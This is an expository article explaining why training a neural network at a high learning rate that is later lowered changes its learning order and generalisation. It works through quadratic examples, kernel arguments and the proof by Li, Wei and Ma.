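# How a large initial learning rate changes what a neural network learns first

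## Learning rates, gradient noise and the puzzle of the crossing accuracy curves

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in steps until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The learning rate, or step size, usually written η, sets how far the weights move at each step. A very low rate makes training slow, and a very high one makes it diverge. A network can fit its training data at a wide range of rates in between, but some of these rates produce better networks than others. A network that starts at a high rate, which is later lowered, often does better on new data than one trained at a low rate from the beginning, although it looks worse for much of training.

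### The update and its noise

The loss on an example measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, and the training loss is the average over all the training examples. The gradient of the training loss lists its slope with respect to each weight. A small enough step against the gradient lowers the training loss.

Computing the gradient on every example before every step is expensive, so the standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates it from a small random batch of B examples:

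wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ĝ(wₜ)

Here w stands for all the weights, t is the step number, and ĝ is the average gradient over the batch. With 50,000 training images and batches of 128, one pass through the data (an epoch) takes 391 steps.

The batch gradient ĝ differs from the full gradient g by random gradient noise, ĝ − g, so each update has a useful part, −ηg, and an error, −η(ĝ − g). Averaging over B examples divides the variance of the noise by B, and multiplying by η multiplies that variance by η². *Improved generalization by noise enhancement* (Mori and Ueda, 2020) gives the same scaling, with the covariance of the noise in a step proportional to η²/B. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) derives a noise scale proportional to η/B for a given training set. The two agree because a higher rate needs fewer steps to travel the same distance,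 which cancels one factor of η. Raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.1 at a fixed batch size therefore makes the variance of the error in each step a hundred times larger, and the noise per unit of distance ten times larger.

Experiments suggest that gradient noise can help a network generalize. Smith and Le trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and varied the batch size. Test accuracy, the share of right answers on images outside the training set, peaked at an intermediate batch size, and the best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude. This is what we would expect if the ratio η/B were what mattered, though the experiment was tiny. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Elsen and De, 2020) reports careful sweeps on a range of popular models. Small or moderate batches could beat very large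 ones on test data, even when both took the same number of steps and the large batches reached a lower training loss.

Annealing means lowering the learning rate during training, either suddenly or gradually. Training for image classifiers traditionally uses a few sudden cuts, while training for language models often uses a schedule in which the rate rises, holds steady and then decays. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) study this schedule in *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training*.

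### The crossing curves

The clearest example of the puzzle is in Li, Wei and Ma (2020), *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*. They trained two copies of a WideResNet, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and ships. One copy started at a learning rate of 0.1 and the other at 0.01. Both trained for 200 epochs, with their rates multiplied by 0.2 at epochs 60, 120 and 150. Li and colleagues did not use data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly shifting and flipping the images.

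Until epoch 60, the low-rate network was more accurate on both the training images and the held-out validation images. When the learning rate was first cut, the high-rate network's accuracy jumped on both sets, and its validation curve crossed above the low-rate network's and stayed there. The final validation accuracies were 90.41% for the high-rate network and 84.93% for the low-rate network.

These numbers come from a single trial. They also don't show on their own that the benefit comes from the first 60 epochs, because both rates shrink by the same factor, so the "large" run's rate stays ten times higher throughout. Even after its first cut, that rate is 0.02, twice the other network's starting rate. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues added a small patch to many of the images and cut the high rate from 0.1 to 0.004, the rate at which the other network trained from start to finish.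 The network that started at the high rate still did better.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, give good reason to doubt that the low-rate network simply needed more training. They trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD at a starting rate of 0.001 and varied only the scale of the random initial weights. With batches of 128, every version fitted more than 99.5% of the training images, yet test accuracy ranged from 85.0% down to 58.6% depending on the initial scale. Extending training to 5,000 epochs left that spread essentially unchanged, but raising the learning rate could shrink it. At a batch size of 16, the gap between the best and worst initial scale fell from 22.8 points at a rate of 0.001 to 9.7 at 0.01 and 4.5 at 0.1. With batches of 128, where each step is less noisy, the gap was still 23.8 points at a rate of 0.01.

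Two networks can fit the same data about equally well but differ a great deal on new data, and the path training takes determines which one it produces. This is possible because a neural network's loss has many minima. A strongly convex loss has only one, so every successful run ends there regardless of its path.

Any explanation has to account for both the high-rate network's early deficit and its late lead. Li and colleagues propose that the cause is learning order, the order in which a network comes to use the different patterns in its data. On their account, the low-rate network is ahead early because it has already learned patterns that the high rate's noise prevents the other network from learning, but as a result it learns other patterns from fewer examples and later falls behind. They prove that this happens in a constructed problem with two kinds of pattern.

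### Easy to fit, easy to generalise

The argument depends on distinguishing two properties that are both commonly called "easy". A pattern is easy to fit if a simple classifier can use it, such as a linear one, which checks the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs. A pattern is easy to generalise if it varies so little that a few examples are enough to learn it. The first property concerns the shape of the boundary between the classes, and the second concerns how much data it takes to locate that boundary. A pattern can have both properties, only one of them, or neither.

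| | Easy to generalise | Hard to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to fit | Each class of digit always appears in its own colour | Two broad clouds of points in a thousand dimensions, with a narrow flat gap between them |
| Hard to fit | Three nearly identical inputs in a row, the middle one positive and the outer two negative | The label depends on whether an odd number of a few hidden switches are on, and some labels are wrong |

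The top-right and bottom-left cells are the two patterns in the proof. A flat boundary separates the clouds perfectly, but finding its direction takes many examples because the error shrinks only like √(d/N), where d is the number of dimensions and N is the number of examples. No flat boundary separates the middle of the three points in a row from both outer ones, so a linear classifier fails however much data it gets, but a network that can learn a curved boundary needs to see each point only a few times. The bottom-right cell is a version of the noisy parity problem, which *Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses to study the built-in biases of different network types.

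Only the first of these properties bears on simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to use simple features before complex ones, or instead of them. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this bias with the well-known task of telling water birds from land birds. A network can use the bird or the background. Water birds mostly appear in front of water, so the background is an easy shortcut, but it fails when a water bird stands on land. The bird's anatomy is a core feature because it predicts the label both in training and in use, while the background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label only in training. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying training dynamics, describes a more abstract example in which networks trained with SGD first learn differences between the average inputs of each class, then correlations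 between inputs, and only later finer statistics.

In the construction of Li and colleagues, the high-rate network learns the simpler, flat boundary first. The low-rate network first learns the bent boundary, because the three points carry so little variation, and neglects the flat one. Learning order therefore doesn't always follow simplicity bias. Experiments disagree on whether real networks behave this way, and on whether the features that a high rate favours are the simple ones or the useful ones.

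### Three things called memorisation

Li and colleagues say that the low-rate network "memorizes" the low-variety pattern. The word has at least three meanings in this literature, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

In their sense it means relying on a low-variety cue, such as the patch in their second experiment, a seven-by-seven-pixel block that varies little within a class and identifies the class. A network that relies on the patch has learned something true of its training data and will classify new images correctly as long as they contain the patch, but it has trouble when the patch is missing.

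Fitting a wrong label is different because there is no regularity to find. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained an Inception network, another standard image classifier, without regularisation. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. When trained on the true labels, also without regularisation, it reached 85.75% on the test images. The network can therefore memorise tens of thousands of arbitrary labels, so a lack of capacity can't be what keeps it from only memorising real data.

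The third sense of memorisation, used for language models, is storing a text verbatim. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) loosely define a training sequence as memorised when the model gives it unusually high probability. A model can reproduce a text without having memorised it, because some text is predictable. To measure this, the researchers prompted the language model OLMo 2 32B with passages from Wikipedia and checked whether it continued them word for word over ten tokens (words or pieces of words). It did this about 24% as often for passages it had never seen as for passages from its training data. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation at that length was therefore predictability, so claims of memorisation need a comparison with similar unseen text.

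### What a small weight change can learn

Explaining why noise might block the learning of one pattern but not another requires a description of what a network can learn from its current weights. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a given input, the activation pattern lists which units are on (positive) and which are off (zero). Three units with weighted inputs of 2, −1 and 0.01 have the pattern on, off, on. A small change to the weights can switch off the third unit but not the first.

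The tangent kernel measures how much a small step on one input changes the output on another. For a network f with weights w it is the inner product of two gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

with both gradients taken with respect to w at its current value. After a small step on x′ alone, the output at x moves by an amount proportional to ηK(x, x′). If the kernel is zero for a pair of inputs, a small step on one leaves the prediction for the other where it was. In the two-layer network that Li and colleagues analyse, where only the first layer trains, the kernel has a simple form: the inner product of the two inputs times the share of units that are on for both. Activation patterns therefore fix the kernel, and the kernel determines which functions small weight changes can learn.

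*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced this kernel and proved that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In networks of finite width, the kernel can change, and the proof about learning order relies on this. Gradient noise at a high learning rate keeps changing the kernel by switching units on and off.

### Curvature and the threshold 2/η

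A high learning rate increases the effect of gradient noise, and its longer steps also interact with the curvature of the loss. This interaction occurs even when every batch contains the whole training set, so that the noise is zero.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, describes the loss's curvature in every direction. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the greatest curvature in any direction. For example, the loss ½(20x² + y²) has a diagonal Hessian with entries 20 and 1, so its sharpness is 20.

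How much curvature a given rate can tolerate follows from one line of algebra. Take a single weight x and the loss L(x) = ½Sx², with S > 0, whose minimum is at zero and whose curvature is S everywhere. The gradient is Sx, and the update becomes

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηSxₜ = (1 − ηS)xₜ

so each step multiplies x by the same factor, 1 − ηS. If ηS is below 1, the weight slides toward zero from one side. Between 1 and 2 the factor is negative but smaller than 1 in size, and the weight hops from one side of the minimum to the other while closing in on it. At ηS = 2 it hops back and forth for ever, and above 2 every hop is longer than the last. Descent therefore settles only if

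S < 2/η

With S = 20 the limiting rate is 0.1. Over three steps, a weight that starts at 1 goes to −0.8, 0.64 and −0.51 at a rate of 0.09, and to −1.2, 1.44 and −1.73 at a rate of 0.11. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to many weights. Along each eigenvector of the Hessian, the weights follow the same one-dimensional update with that direction's curvature in place of S, so the direction with the highest curvature diverges first as the rate rises.

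The inequality also sets a limit on how sharp a minimum can be for training to stay there at a given learning rate. A rate of 0.1 allows a sharpness of up to 20, and a rate of 0.01 allows up to 200. A minimum within the limit is called a stable minimum for that rate.

The 2/η threshold applies to plain gradient descent on the full training set. Adding the common form of momentum, in which each step carries over a fraction β of the previous one, raises it to (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η at the usual β of 0.9. Training with small batches requires a different measure from sharpness, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes one that averages a directional curvature over batches. Real losses are also not quadratic, and crossing the threshold does not normally ruin training. Cohen and colleagues found that a network's sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and then hover there, while the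 loss fluctuates from step to step but still falls in the long run. They named this regime the edge of stability.

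## The simplest case: a quadratic loss with one steep and one shallow direction

On a quadratic loss, each eigenvector of the Hessian has its own shrinking factor, 1 − ηλᵢ, where λᵢ is the curvature in that direction. The distance eᵢ left to the minimum after t steps at a constant rate is therefore

eᵢ(t) = (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ eᵢ(0)

A direction converges quickly when its factor 1 − ηλᵢ is near zero, and slowly when the factor is near 1 or −1. At a low learning rate, the shallowest direction has the factor closest to 1, so it converges last. At a rate just under 2/λ, where λ is the curvature of the steepest direction, that direction's factor is close to −1, so it converges last instead. The learning rate can therefore change what a model has learned by the time training stops, even when the loss is convex with a single minimum and the gradients have no noise.

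### A worked example

The training loss is ½(x² + 0.01y²), which has curvature 1 in x and 0.01 in y. Both runs start at (1, 1) and stop when the loss reaches 0.001.

The first run uses η = 0.1 throughout. Each step multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.999, so x is practically zero after 100 steps and nearly all the remaining loss comes from y. The loss reaches 0.001 only when y has fallen to about 0.447, which takes 805 steps.

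The second run takes 100 steps at η = 2 and then switches to η = 0.1. A rate of 2 is exactly the stability threshold for x, so x alternates between 1 and −1. Meanwhile, y shrinks by 2% a step and reaches 0.133. After 30 steps at the lower rate, x is 0.042 and y is 0.129, and the run stops.

Suppose that the test loss is ½(x² + y²), which counts the two directions equally.

| Run | Step | x | y | Training loss | Test loss |
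|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 100 | 0.00003 | 0.905 | 0.0041 | 0.409 |
| 2, before the cut | 100 | 1 | 0.133 | 0.500 | 0.509 |
| 0.1 throughout | 130 | 0.000001 | 0.878 | 0.0039 | 0.385 |
| 2, then 0.1 | 130 (stops) | 0.042 | 0.129 | 0.00098 | 0.0092 |
| 0.1 throughout | 805 (stops) | 0.000000 | 0.447 | 0.0010 | 0.100 |

At step 100, the high-rate run has higher training and test loss than the low-rate run. Thirty steps after the learning rate is cut, both of its losses are lower, and at equal training loss its test loss is about one-eleventh of the low-rate run's. Li and colleagues saw the same crossing in their image classifiers.

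Optimisation alone explains some of the crossing. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied a quadratic with noisy gradients and no separate test loss. A high learning rate followed by decay gave a higher loss at first than a low fixed rate, but a lower loss at the end, because it made more progress in the shallow direction. Choosing the rate that gives the lowest loss over the next few steps therefore favours rates that are far too low. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, apply a similar picture to language models, comparing the loss surface to a steep-sided valley with a river running along it.

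In this example, the learning rate affects test loss at *equal* training loss only under two more conditions. First, training must stop before convergence. If the low-rate run continues to about step 2,050, its y also reaches 0.129, and its test loss is 0.0083, slightly lower than the annealed run's. Given unlimited time, both runs reach (0, 0). Second, the test loss must weight the directions differently from the training loss. If the two losses were the same function, equal training losses would mean equal test losses, and the high rate would only save time.

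### Where the mismatch could come from

*Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems* (Nakkiran, 2020) gives an example in which a small sample alone can create a mismatch between the training and test losses. Each input is one of two perpendicular unit vectors, with equal probability, and the label is an exact linear function of the input. The training set has three examples. With probability 3/4, it contains one vector twice and the other once, so the training loss weights the two directions by 2/3 and 1/3, while the test loss weights each by 1/2.

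If training stops at a small loss ε, the test loss is 0.75ε when all the remaining error lies in the over-represented direction and 1.5ε when it all lies in the other direction. Gradient descent with infinitesimal steps fits the over-represented direction twice as fast, so most of the remaining error lies in the other direction and the test loss is close to 1.5ε. If training instead begins with steps large enough to oscillate in the over-represented direction and then switches to infinitesimal steps, most of the remaining error lies in the over-represented direction and the test loss is close to 0.75ε. In the remaining quarter of cases, all three examples are the same and the two methods behave identically.

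In general, at training loss ε, the test loss lies between ε times the smallest ratio of test weight to training weight and ε times the largest. In the worked example these ratios are 1 and 100, so the test loss at stopping could be between 0.001 and 0.1. The low rate ended at 0.1, the worst possible value. A high rate helps when the steep directions count for relatively less in the test loss than in the training loss. This is not guaranteed, and a test loss that gave the steep direction relatively more weight would favour the low rate.

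Beugnot, Mairal and Rudi (2022), in *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods*, extend the argument to realistic problems. A kernel method learns a weighted sum of fixed features of the input, so its squared loss is quadratic in the weights even when the function it learns is far from linear. They need neither noise nor annealing, only a constant rate in the range

2/(λ₁ + λₙ) < η < 2/λ₁

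where λ₁ is the largest curvature and λₙ the smallest. At the lower end the steepest and shallowest directions shrink equally fast, and above it the steepest is the slowest of all. Their theorem compares a run in this range with a run below it, both stopped at about the same training loss. Under some technical conditions, the high-rate run's test error is at most 34κ_U/κ_T times the other's. Here κ_T is the ratio of largest to smallest curvature in the training loss, and κ_U is the same ratio for the test loss. The bound guarantees an improvement only if the training loss is more than 34 times as lopsided as the test loss.

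Beugnot and colleagues argue that classification creates such a gap even when training and test data come from the same distribution. The squared training loss weights each direction by how much the data vary along it. But a classifier only has to get the sign of its output right. When a clear margin separates the classes, it gets the sign right for every input once its weights are close enough to the ideal ones. This closeness is measured by a distance that counts every direction equally, so κ_U is 1.

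They tested this on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, after passing the images through a fixed kernel network. Test accuracy rose as the learning rate approached the threshold. The advantage of a large rate grew when they made the kernel wider, which increases the difference in steepness between directions of the training loss. It vanished when they trained to a lower loss. They expect a much smaller advantage in ordinary regression, because with more data the training loss comes to weight the directions the same way the test loss does.

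### How close to the threshold?

The range is narrow, running from 1.980 to 2 in the worked example. Training at a constant rate of 1.99 stops after 310 steps with a test loss just under 0.001, compared with 0.100 for the low-rate run. Training at 1.9 stops after 44 steps, but its test loss is 0.092, hardly better than the low-rate run's. Beugnot and colleagues set the high rate at 99.999% of the threshold in one experiment.

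Small batches may relax this requirement. *Direction Matters* (Wu, Braverman and colleagues, 2020) starts with two training points at right angles, one longer than the other. The average loss has curvature 4 in the long point's direction and 1 in the short one's. The loss on a single point has twice the curvature in that point's direction, because it isn't averaged with the other point's loss, which is flat there. At a learning rate of 0.275, full-batch descent multiplies the steep error by −0.1 and the shallow error by 0.725 at each step, so it fits the steep direction first. SGD, taking one point at a time, multiplies them by −1.2 and 0.45 over each pass through the data. It fits the shallow direction while the steep error grows, and fits the steep direction only after the learning rate drops.

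A similar result has been proved for linear regression with many more dimensions than examples and nearly perpendicular training inputs. Full-batch gradient descent could in principle produce the same effect, but only at learning rates too high to use with a large dataset. Gradient noise therefore isn't essential to the effect, though it may allow it to occur at ordinary learning rates.

The learning rate that minimizes training loss can be far from the one that minimizes test loss. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) study linear regression in which the label depends only on one strong signal direction and not on the many weaker nuisance directions. Their simplest version has one training example and one step from zero. With a signal variance of 100 and 1,000 nuisance directions, a learning rate of 1/1,100 fits the example exactly, but the test error is 0.83, compared with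 1 for always predicting zero. The best rate, 1/110, lowers the test error to 0.09, but the model then predicts 10 on the training example, whose label is 1, so the squared training error is 81.

This happens because the step stores the training example's nuisance values in the weights along with the signal. A new input has different nuisance values, which mostly cancel against the stored ones, but the training example matches them exactly. The result extends to one pass of SGD over many examples. In this setting, a high learning rate helps by leaving the training data badly fitted, so the setting is a poor model of image classifiers that end up fitting nearly all their training images.

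### The order of learning in a fixed kernel

The quadratic example suggests that long, noisy steps blur broad patterns, so the network learns fine detail first. The account of Li and colleagues can be read the opposite way, with these steps blurring fine detail, as if the network had a coarser kernel, so that it learns broad patterns first.

With a fixed kernel and squared loss, each direction of the quadratic corresponds to an eigenfunction of the kernel, and the curvature in that direction is the eigenfunction's eigenvalue. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) states that, with small steps, the error in each eigenfunction decays exponentially at a speed set by its eigenvalue. The eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues are often the simple ones that vary slowly with the input.

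*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) worked this out for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, where the eigenfunctions are the sphere's counterparts of sine waves. The eigenvalues predicted how long real networks, shallow and deep, took to learn each frequency. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) found that the eigenvalues fall steadily as the frequency rises. *Machine Learning from a Continuous Viewpoint* (2019) includes an exception, in which a component of frequency 5 converges before one of frequency 1.

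So with a fixed kernel, a model trained at a low learning rate usually learns coarse patterns first. At a rate close to the threshold, the smooth functions keep oscillating while finer ones settle. Beugnot and colleagues point out that this higher-rate order is the reverse of that in standard regularisation methods for kernels, which fit the steepest directions first.

The usual order can also be useful. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) finds that test loss in kernel regression reaches its lowest point before training has converged, and that functions with larger eigenvalues are learned earlier and more accurately. Stopping at the lowest test loss leaves much of the fine detail unfitted, including detail that is only noise in the labels. A learning rate that fitted the fine detail first would presumably give less protection against fitting that noise.

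Adding gradient noise to a fixed kernel doesn't obviously support the coarse-first account. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) splits the loss into a signal term, which follows the path of full-batch descent, and a term for accumulated noise. Higher learning rates make more progress along that path but add more noise, which fades as training continues. The learning-rate schedule changes how far learning has got and how much noise remains, but it doesn't move the coarse functions ahead of the fine ones. The coarse-first account therefore needs another mechanism, such as the one Li and colleagues describe, in which noise changes the kernel itself.

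### Are convex accounts beside the point?

In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023) call explanations based on strongly convex models "inherently incomplete". They think the main question is which of a large network's many zero-loss solutions training reaches, and they propose that large steps favour sparse features. When they trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, test error ranged from 12% to 35% depending on the learning rate and its schedule.

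A strongly convex loss has only one minimum, so it can't model a choice between solutions. Having many minima isn't enough either. The linear regressions in *Direction Matters* have infinitely many zero-loss solutions, but SGD and full-batch gradient descent, if they converge, both end at the one closest to the starting point, and the learning rate affects only the direction from which they approach it.

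Nakkiran anticipates part of this objection. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which a network can push toward zero but never bring to zero, so in practice training always stops early. This is a fair point, but it implies that a low-rate network should catch up if training continues, and the gaps that Das and colleagues saw at a low rate persisted over 5,000 epochs. Progress along a very shallow direction could take longer than that, so their result doesn't rule out the convex mechanism as the full explanation, but does make it less likely. Nakkiran also concedes that the example has only one basin, while the losses of real networks have many, and that the initial rate seems to influence which one a network ends up in.

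Andriushchenko and colleagues raise another difficulty, this one about the bouncing itself. On a quadratic, full-batch descent keeps bouncing at a constant size only when the learning rate is exactly 2/λ₁, as in the worked example, and nobody would hit that rate by accident. But on some non-quadratic losses, descent neither settles nor diverges over a whole interval of rates.

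## How noise blocks the finely tuned pattern: the proof of Li, Wei and Ma

With a fixed kernel and a learning rate near the stability threshold, a model learns the broad patterns last. Li and colleagues prove that a network whose kernel isn't fixed can learn them first. In their example, noise at a high learning rate keeps changing which units are on, so the network can't learn a pattern that depends on a few particular units until the rate drops. It can still learn a broad pattern that doesn't depend on particular units.

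### The data

Each input is a pair of vectors (x₁, x₂) with d coordinates each, and the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first vector carries a pattern P that is easy to fit but hard to generalise, and the second carries a pattern Q that is hard to fit but easy to generalise.

P is a round Gaussian cloud, cut in two by a flat boundary, with the halves pushed apart:

x₁ = n + y w*/√d

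Here w* is a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, and n is Gaussian noise with variance 1/d in each coordinate, restricted to the side of the boundary that matches the label. The sign of w*·x₁ always gives the right label. But x₁ has a length of about 1, and its component along w* is only of order 1/√d. With d = 1,000, the gap between each half and the boundary is just 0.03, and the other 999 directions contain only noise. Finding w* therefore takes many examples.

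Q uses only three directions: z − ζ, z and z + ζ, where z has length 1 and ζ is a short vector at right angles to it. Positive examples are multiples of z, and negative examples are multiples of z − ζ or z + ζ, with a random multiplier between 0 and 1. The length of ζ is r = d^(−3/4), which is 0.0056 for d = 1,000, so neighbouring directions are about a third of a degree apart. Li and colleagues call Q "memorizable", meaning that it varies little.

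A share p of the examples carry only P (x₂ is zero), a share q carry only Q (x₁ is zero), and the rest carry both. The published version by Li and colleagues introduces the idea with 20% P only, 20% Q only and 60% mixed, though the theorems use a much smaller p. Either pattern is enough to classify a mixed example, so a network that has learned one pattern learns little about the other from mixed examples.

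### The network and the two training runs

The network has m ReLU units:

f(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(0, vᵢ·x)

Each output weight uᵢ is fixed at random to 1/√m or −1/√m, and training changes only the vectors vᵢ. Some units take only x₁ as input and others only x₂, so the output is a sum h(x₁) + g(x₂), where h has to learn P and g has to learn Q.

The loss on an example is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yf)), which equals log 2, or about 0.69, when the output is zero and the network is only guessing. Each step computes the gradient of the training loss L on all N examples, adds noise and shrinks the weights slightly:

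vᵢ ← (1 − ηλ)vᵢ − η(∇ᵢL + ξᵢ)

The noise ξᵢ is Gaussian with variance τ² in every coordinate and is redrawn at each step. It represents the gradient noise of small batches. The shrinking is weight decay with strength λ = d^(−5/4).

The high-rate run uses learning rate η₁ until the training loss falls to q log 2 + ε₁, where ε₁ is small. At that level the network has fitted everything except the examples with only Q, where it still does no better than chance. The rate then drops to a much smaller η₂, and training continues until the loss reaches √(ε₁/q). The low-rate run uses η₂ from the start and trains to the same loss or lower.

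### How much noise the weights carry

Each weight is the sum of a signal, which accumulates from the gradients, and noise, which comes from the random initial value and the injected ξ. At each step, weight decay shrinks the existing noise and the update adds new noise with variance η²τ². Li and colleagues choose the initial variance τ₀² so that the two effects balance at the high rate:

(1 − η₁λ)²τ₀² + η₁²τ² = τ₀²

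Expanding the square and collecting terms gives η₁λ(2 − η₁λ)τ₀² = η₁²τ², and because η₁λ is tiny,

τ₀² ≈ η₁τ²/(2λ)

The steady variance is therefore proportional to the learning rate. The noise stays this size throughout the high-rate phase, but its values keep changing. After k steps, a fraction of about 2η₁λk of the variance comes from noise added during those steps, as long as that fraction is small.

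The noise largely determines which units are on, but it adds almost nothing to the output, because the output weights have random signs and the noise cancels across units. The signal is tiny in each unit, but it is coordinated across units and adds up. The proof assumes a network so wide that the signal can switch very few units on or off. The activation pattern is then essentially random, and the network must learn with the pattern set by the noise.

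### Why the network can't learn Q at the high rate

To fit Q, the function g must be negative at z − ζ, positive at z and negative again at z + ζ. This bend can be measured by

D = g(z + ζ) + g(z − ζ) − 2g(z)

Outputs of −1, 1 and −1 give D = −4, while any linear function gives D = 0.

A unit that is on for all three directions, or off for all three, acts linearly on them and adds nothing to D. Only units that switch between z − ζ and z + ζ can contribute to D. In principle, two such units are enough, one on only at z − ζ and the other on only at z + ζ, if both have negative output weights and a small positive constant is added. The three directions span an angle of about 2r, so a random unit switches within it with probability 2r/π. For d = 1,000, that is 0.36% of the units.

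If the same units kept switching there, they could produce a more than large enough bend. Weight decay limits the signal in each unit to about 1/(λ√m). On the order of rm units switch, each with an output weight of size 1/√m, so together they could produce a bend of order r/λ = √d. For d = 1,000, that is about 32, well above the 4 that the outputs above require.

The noise prevents this by constantly replacing the switching units. A unit leaves the group when its response to z changes by about r times its typical size, which takes about r²/(2η₁λ) steps. For d = 1,000, that is 0.09/η₁ steps, compared with 1,000/η₁ or more for the high-rate phase. A unit now in the group has therefore spent nearly all its time outside it. All units that are on for all three directions receive the same update, apart from the sign of their output weights.

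Its signal therefore holds almost no information about where it will switch later. That information is essential, because a switching unit that is off at z and one that is on at z affect D in opposite ways. The two kinds are equally common and carry almost the same signal, so their effects nearly cancel. This costs another factor of r, and the remaining bend is at most of order

r²/λ = d^(−1/4)

apart from logarithmic factors. The limit holds for 1/(η₁λ) steps, which is longer than the high-rate phase. Until the rate drops, the loss on examples with only Q stays near log 2, and the training loss can't fall much below q log 2. With q = 0.2, this loss plateau is at 0.14.

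Li and colleagues describe the process as learning with a kernel that keeps changing. In a very wide network, the tangent kernel's value for a given pair of inputs actually hardly changes, because it averages over so many units. What changes is which units contribute to it. The effect at step t of an update made at an earlier step s depends on the share of units that were on for the training input at s and are on for the new input at t. If the angle between the inputs is θ, the standard formula for two correlated Gaussian variables gives this share as

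1/4 + arcsin(ρ cos θ)/(2π)

where ρ = (1 − η₁λ)^(t − s) is the correlation between the old noise and the new.

Right after an update, ρ is 1 and the share peaks sharply at θ = 0, falling in proportion to θ. As the noise changes, the peak becomes rounded, and for small angles the share falls only in proportion to θ². For d = 1,000, moving from z to z + ζ lowers the share by 0.0009 right after the update, but by only 0.000025 once 1% of the noise variance has been replaced. In this sense the noise restricts the network to coarse kernels, so it can still build up a function that varies slowly with direction, but not one that changes sign within a third of a degree.

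### Why the same noise doesn't block P

P has a solution that doesn't depend on which units are on. In this solution, the signal in every unit points along w*, or against it if the unit's output weight is negative. The output is then proportional to w*·x₁ times the share of units that are on. In a wide network about half the units are on for any input, so the output stays nearly the same when the noise changes which ones are on.

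Gradient descent can find this solution even though the activation pattern keeps changing. For a fixed pattern, the output is linear in the signal, so the loss is convex. The noise changes the pattern, and therefore the loss, at every step, but all these convex losses share the same good solution.

A small gradient step on a convex function brings the weights closer to any point where the function is sufficiently lower. As long as the current loss exceeds the loss at the shared solution by at least μ, each step reduces the squared distance to that solution by at least η₁μ. The squared distance starts at order d, up to logarithmic factors, and can't fall below zero, so the high-rate phase needs about d/(η₁ε₁) steps.

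Q has no such shared solution, because weights that bend the function correctly under one activation pattern are in the wrong units under a later one. By the end of the high-rate phase, the network has learned P from all the examples that contain it, which make up a fraction 1 − q of the data.

### What changes when the rate drops

After the learning rate is cut, the old noise remains in the weights for about 1/(η₂λ) steps. The noise added over that time has at most 2η₂/η₁ times the variance of the old noise, so only a fraction of order √(η₂/η₁) of the units differ from their state at the cut. If η₂ is small enough, the units that switch near z at the cut continue to do so. They can then build up distinct signals, and the network learns Q.

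The network also keeps what it has learned about P. The units that take x₁ as input keep nearly the same activation pattern, and their weights need to change only a little. The squared size of the change needed to learn Q is of order 1/r = d^(3/4), which is small compared with d when d is large.

The proof, however, cuts the learning rate far more than the experiments do. It sets η₂/η₁ to roughly (λrε₁)², which is less than d^(−4), so for d = 1,000 the rate falls by a factor of more than a trillion. In their experiments, Li and colleagues cut it by a factor of 5 at a time or, in the patch experiment, by 25. The proof uses loose bounds, so a smaller cut may well be enough, but it doesn't show that a factor of 25 would be.

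### Why the low rate fails

At the low rate, the activation pattern hardly changes from its initial state, so the network can learn either pattern. It learns Q sooner because a solution for Q is closer to the starting point. Learning Q takes on the order of d^(3/4)/η₂ steps, compared with d/η₂ for P, ignoring the dependence on the target loss.

With the logistic loss, an example's weight in the gradient is 1/(1 + e^(yf)), which is 0.5 when the output f is zero but only 0.007 once yf reaches 5. Because f is the sum of the two parts, fitting a mixed example through Q also removes most of its gradient for the units that read x₁, even though those units have learned nothing from it. The low-rate network therefore has to learn P almost entirely from the examples that contain only P.

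The theorems assume that these examples are scarce. They set N = d/κ² and p ≈ κ²/2 for a small number κ, so the expected number of P-only examples is pN ≈ d/2. A linear classifier can fit any labels on d/2 random points in d dimensions, so the network can fit all these examples without finding w*. It instead learns a direction a that is a combination of the P-only training inputs and whose cosine with w* is at most 0.9.

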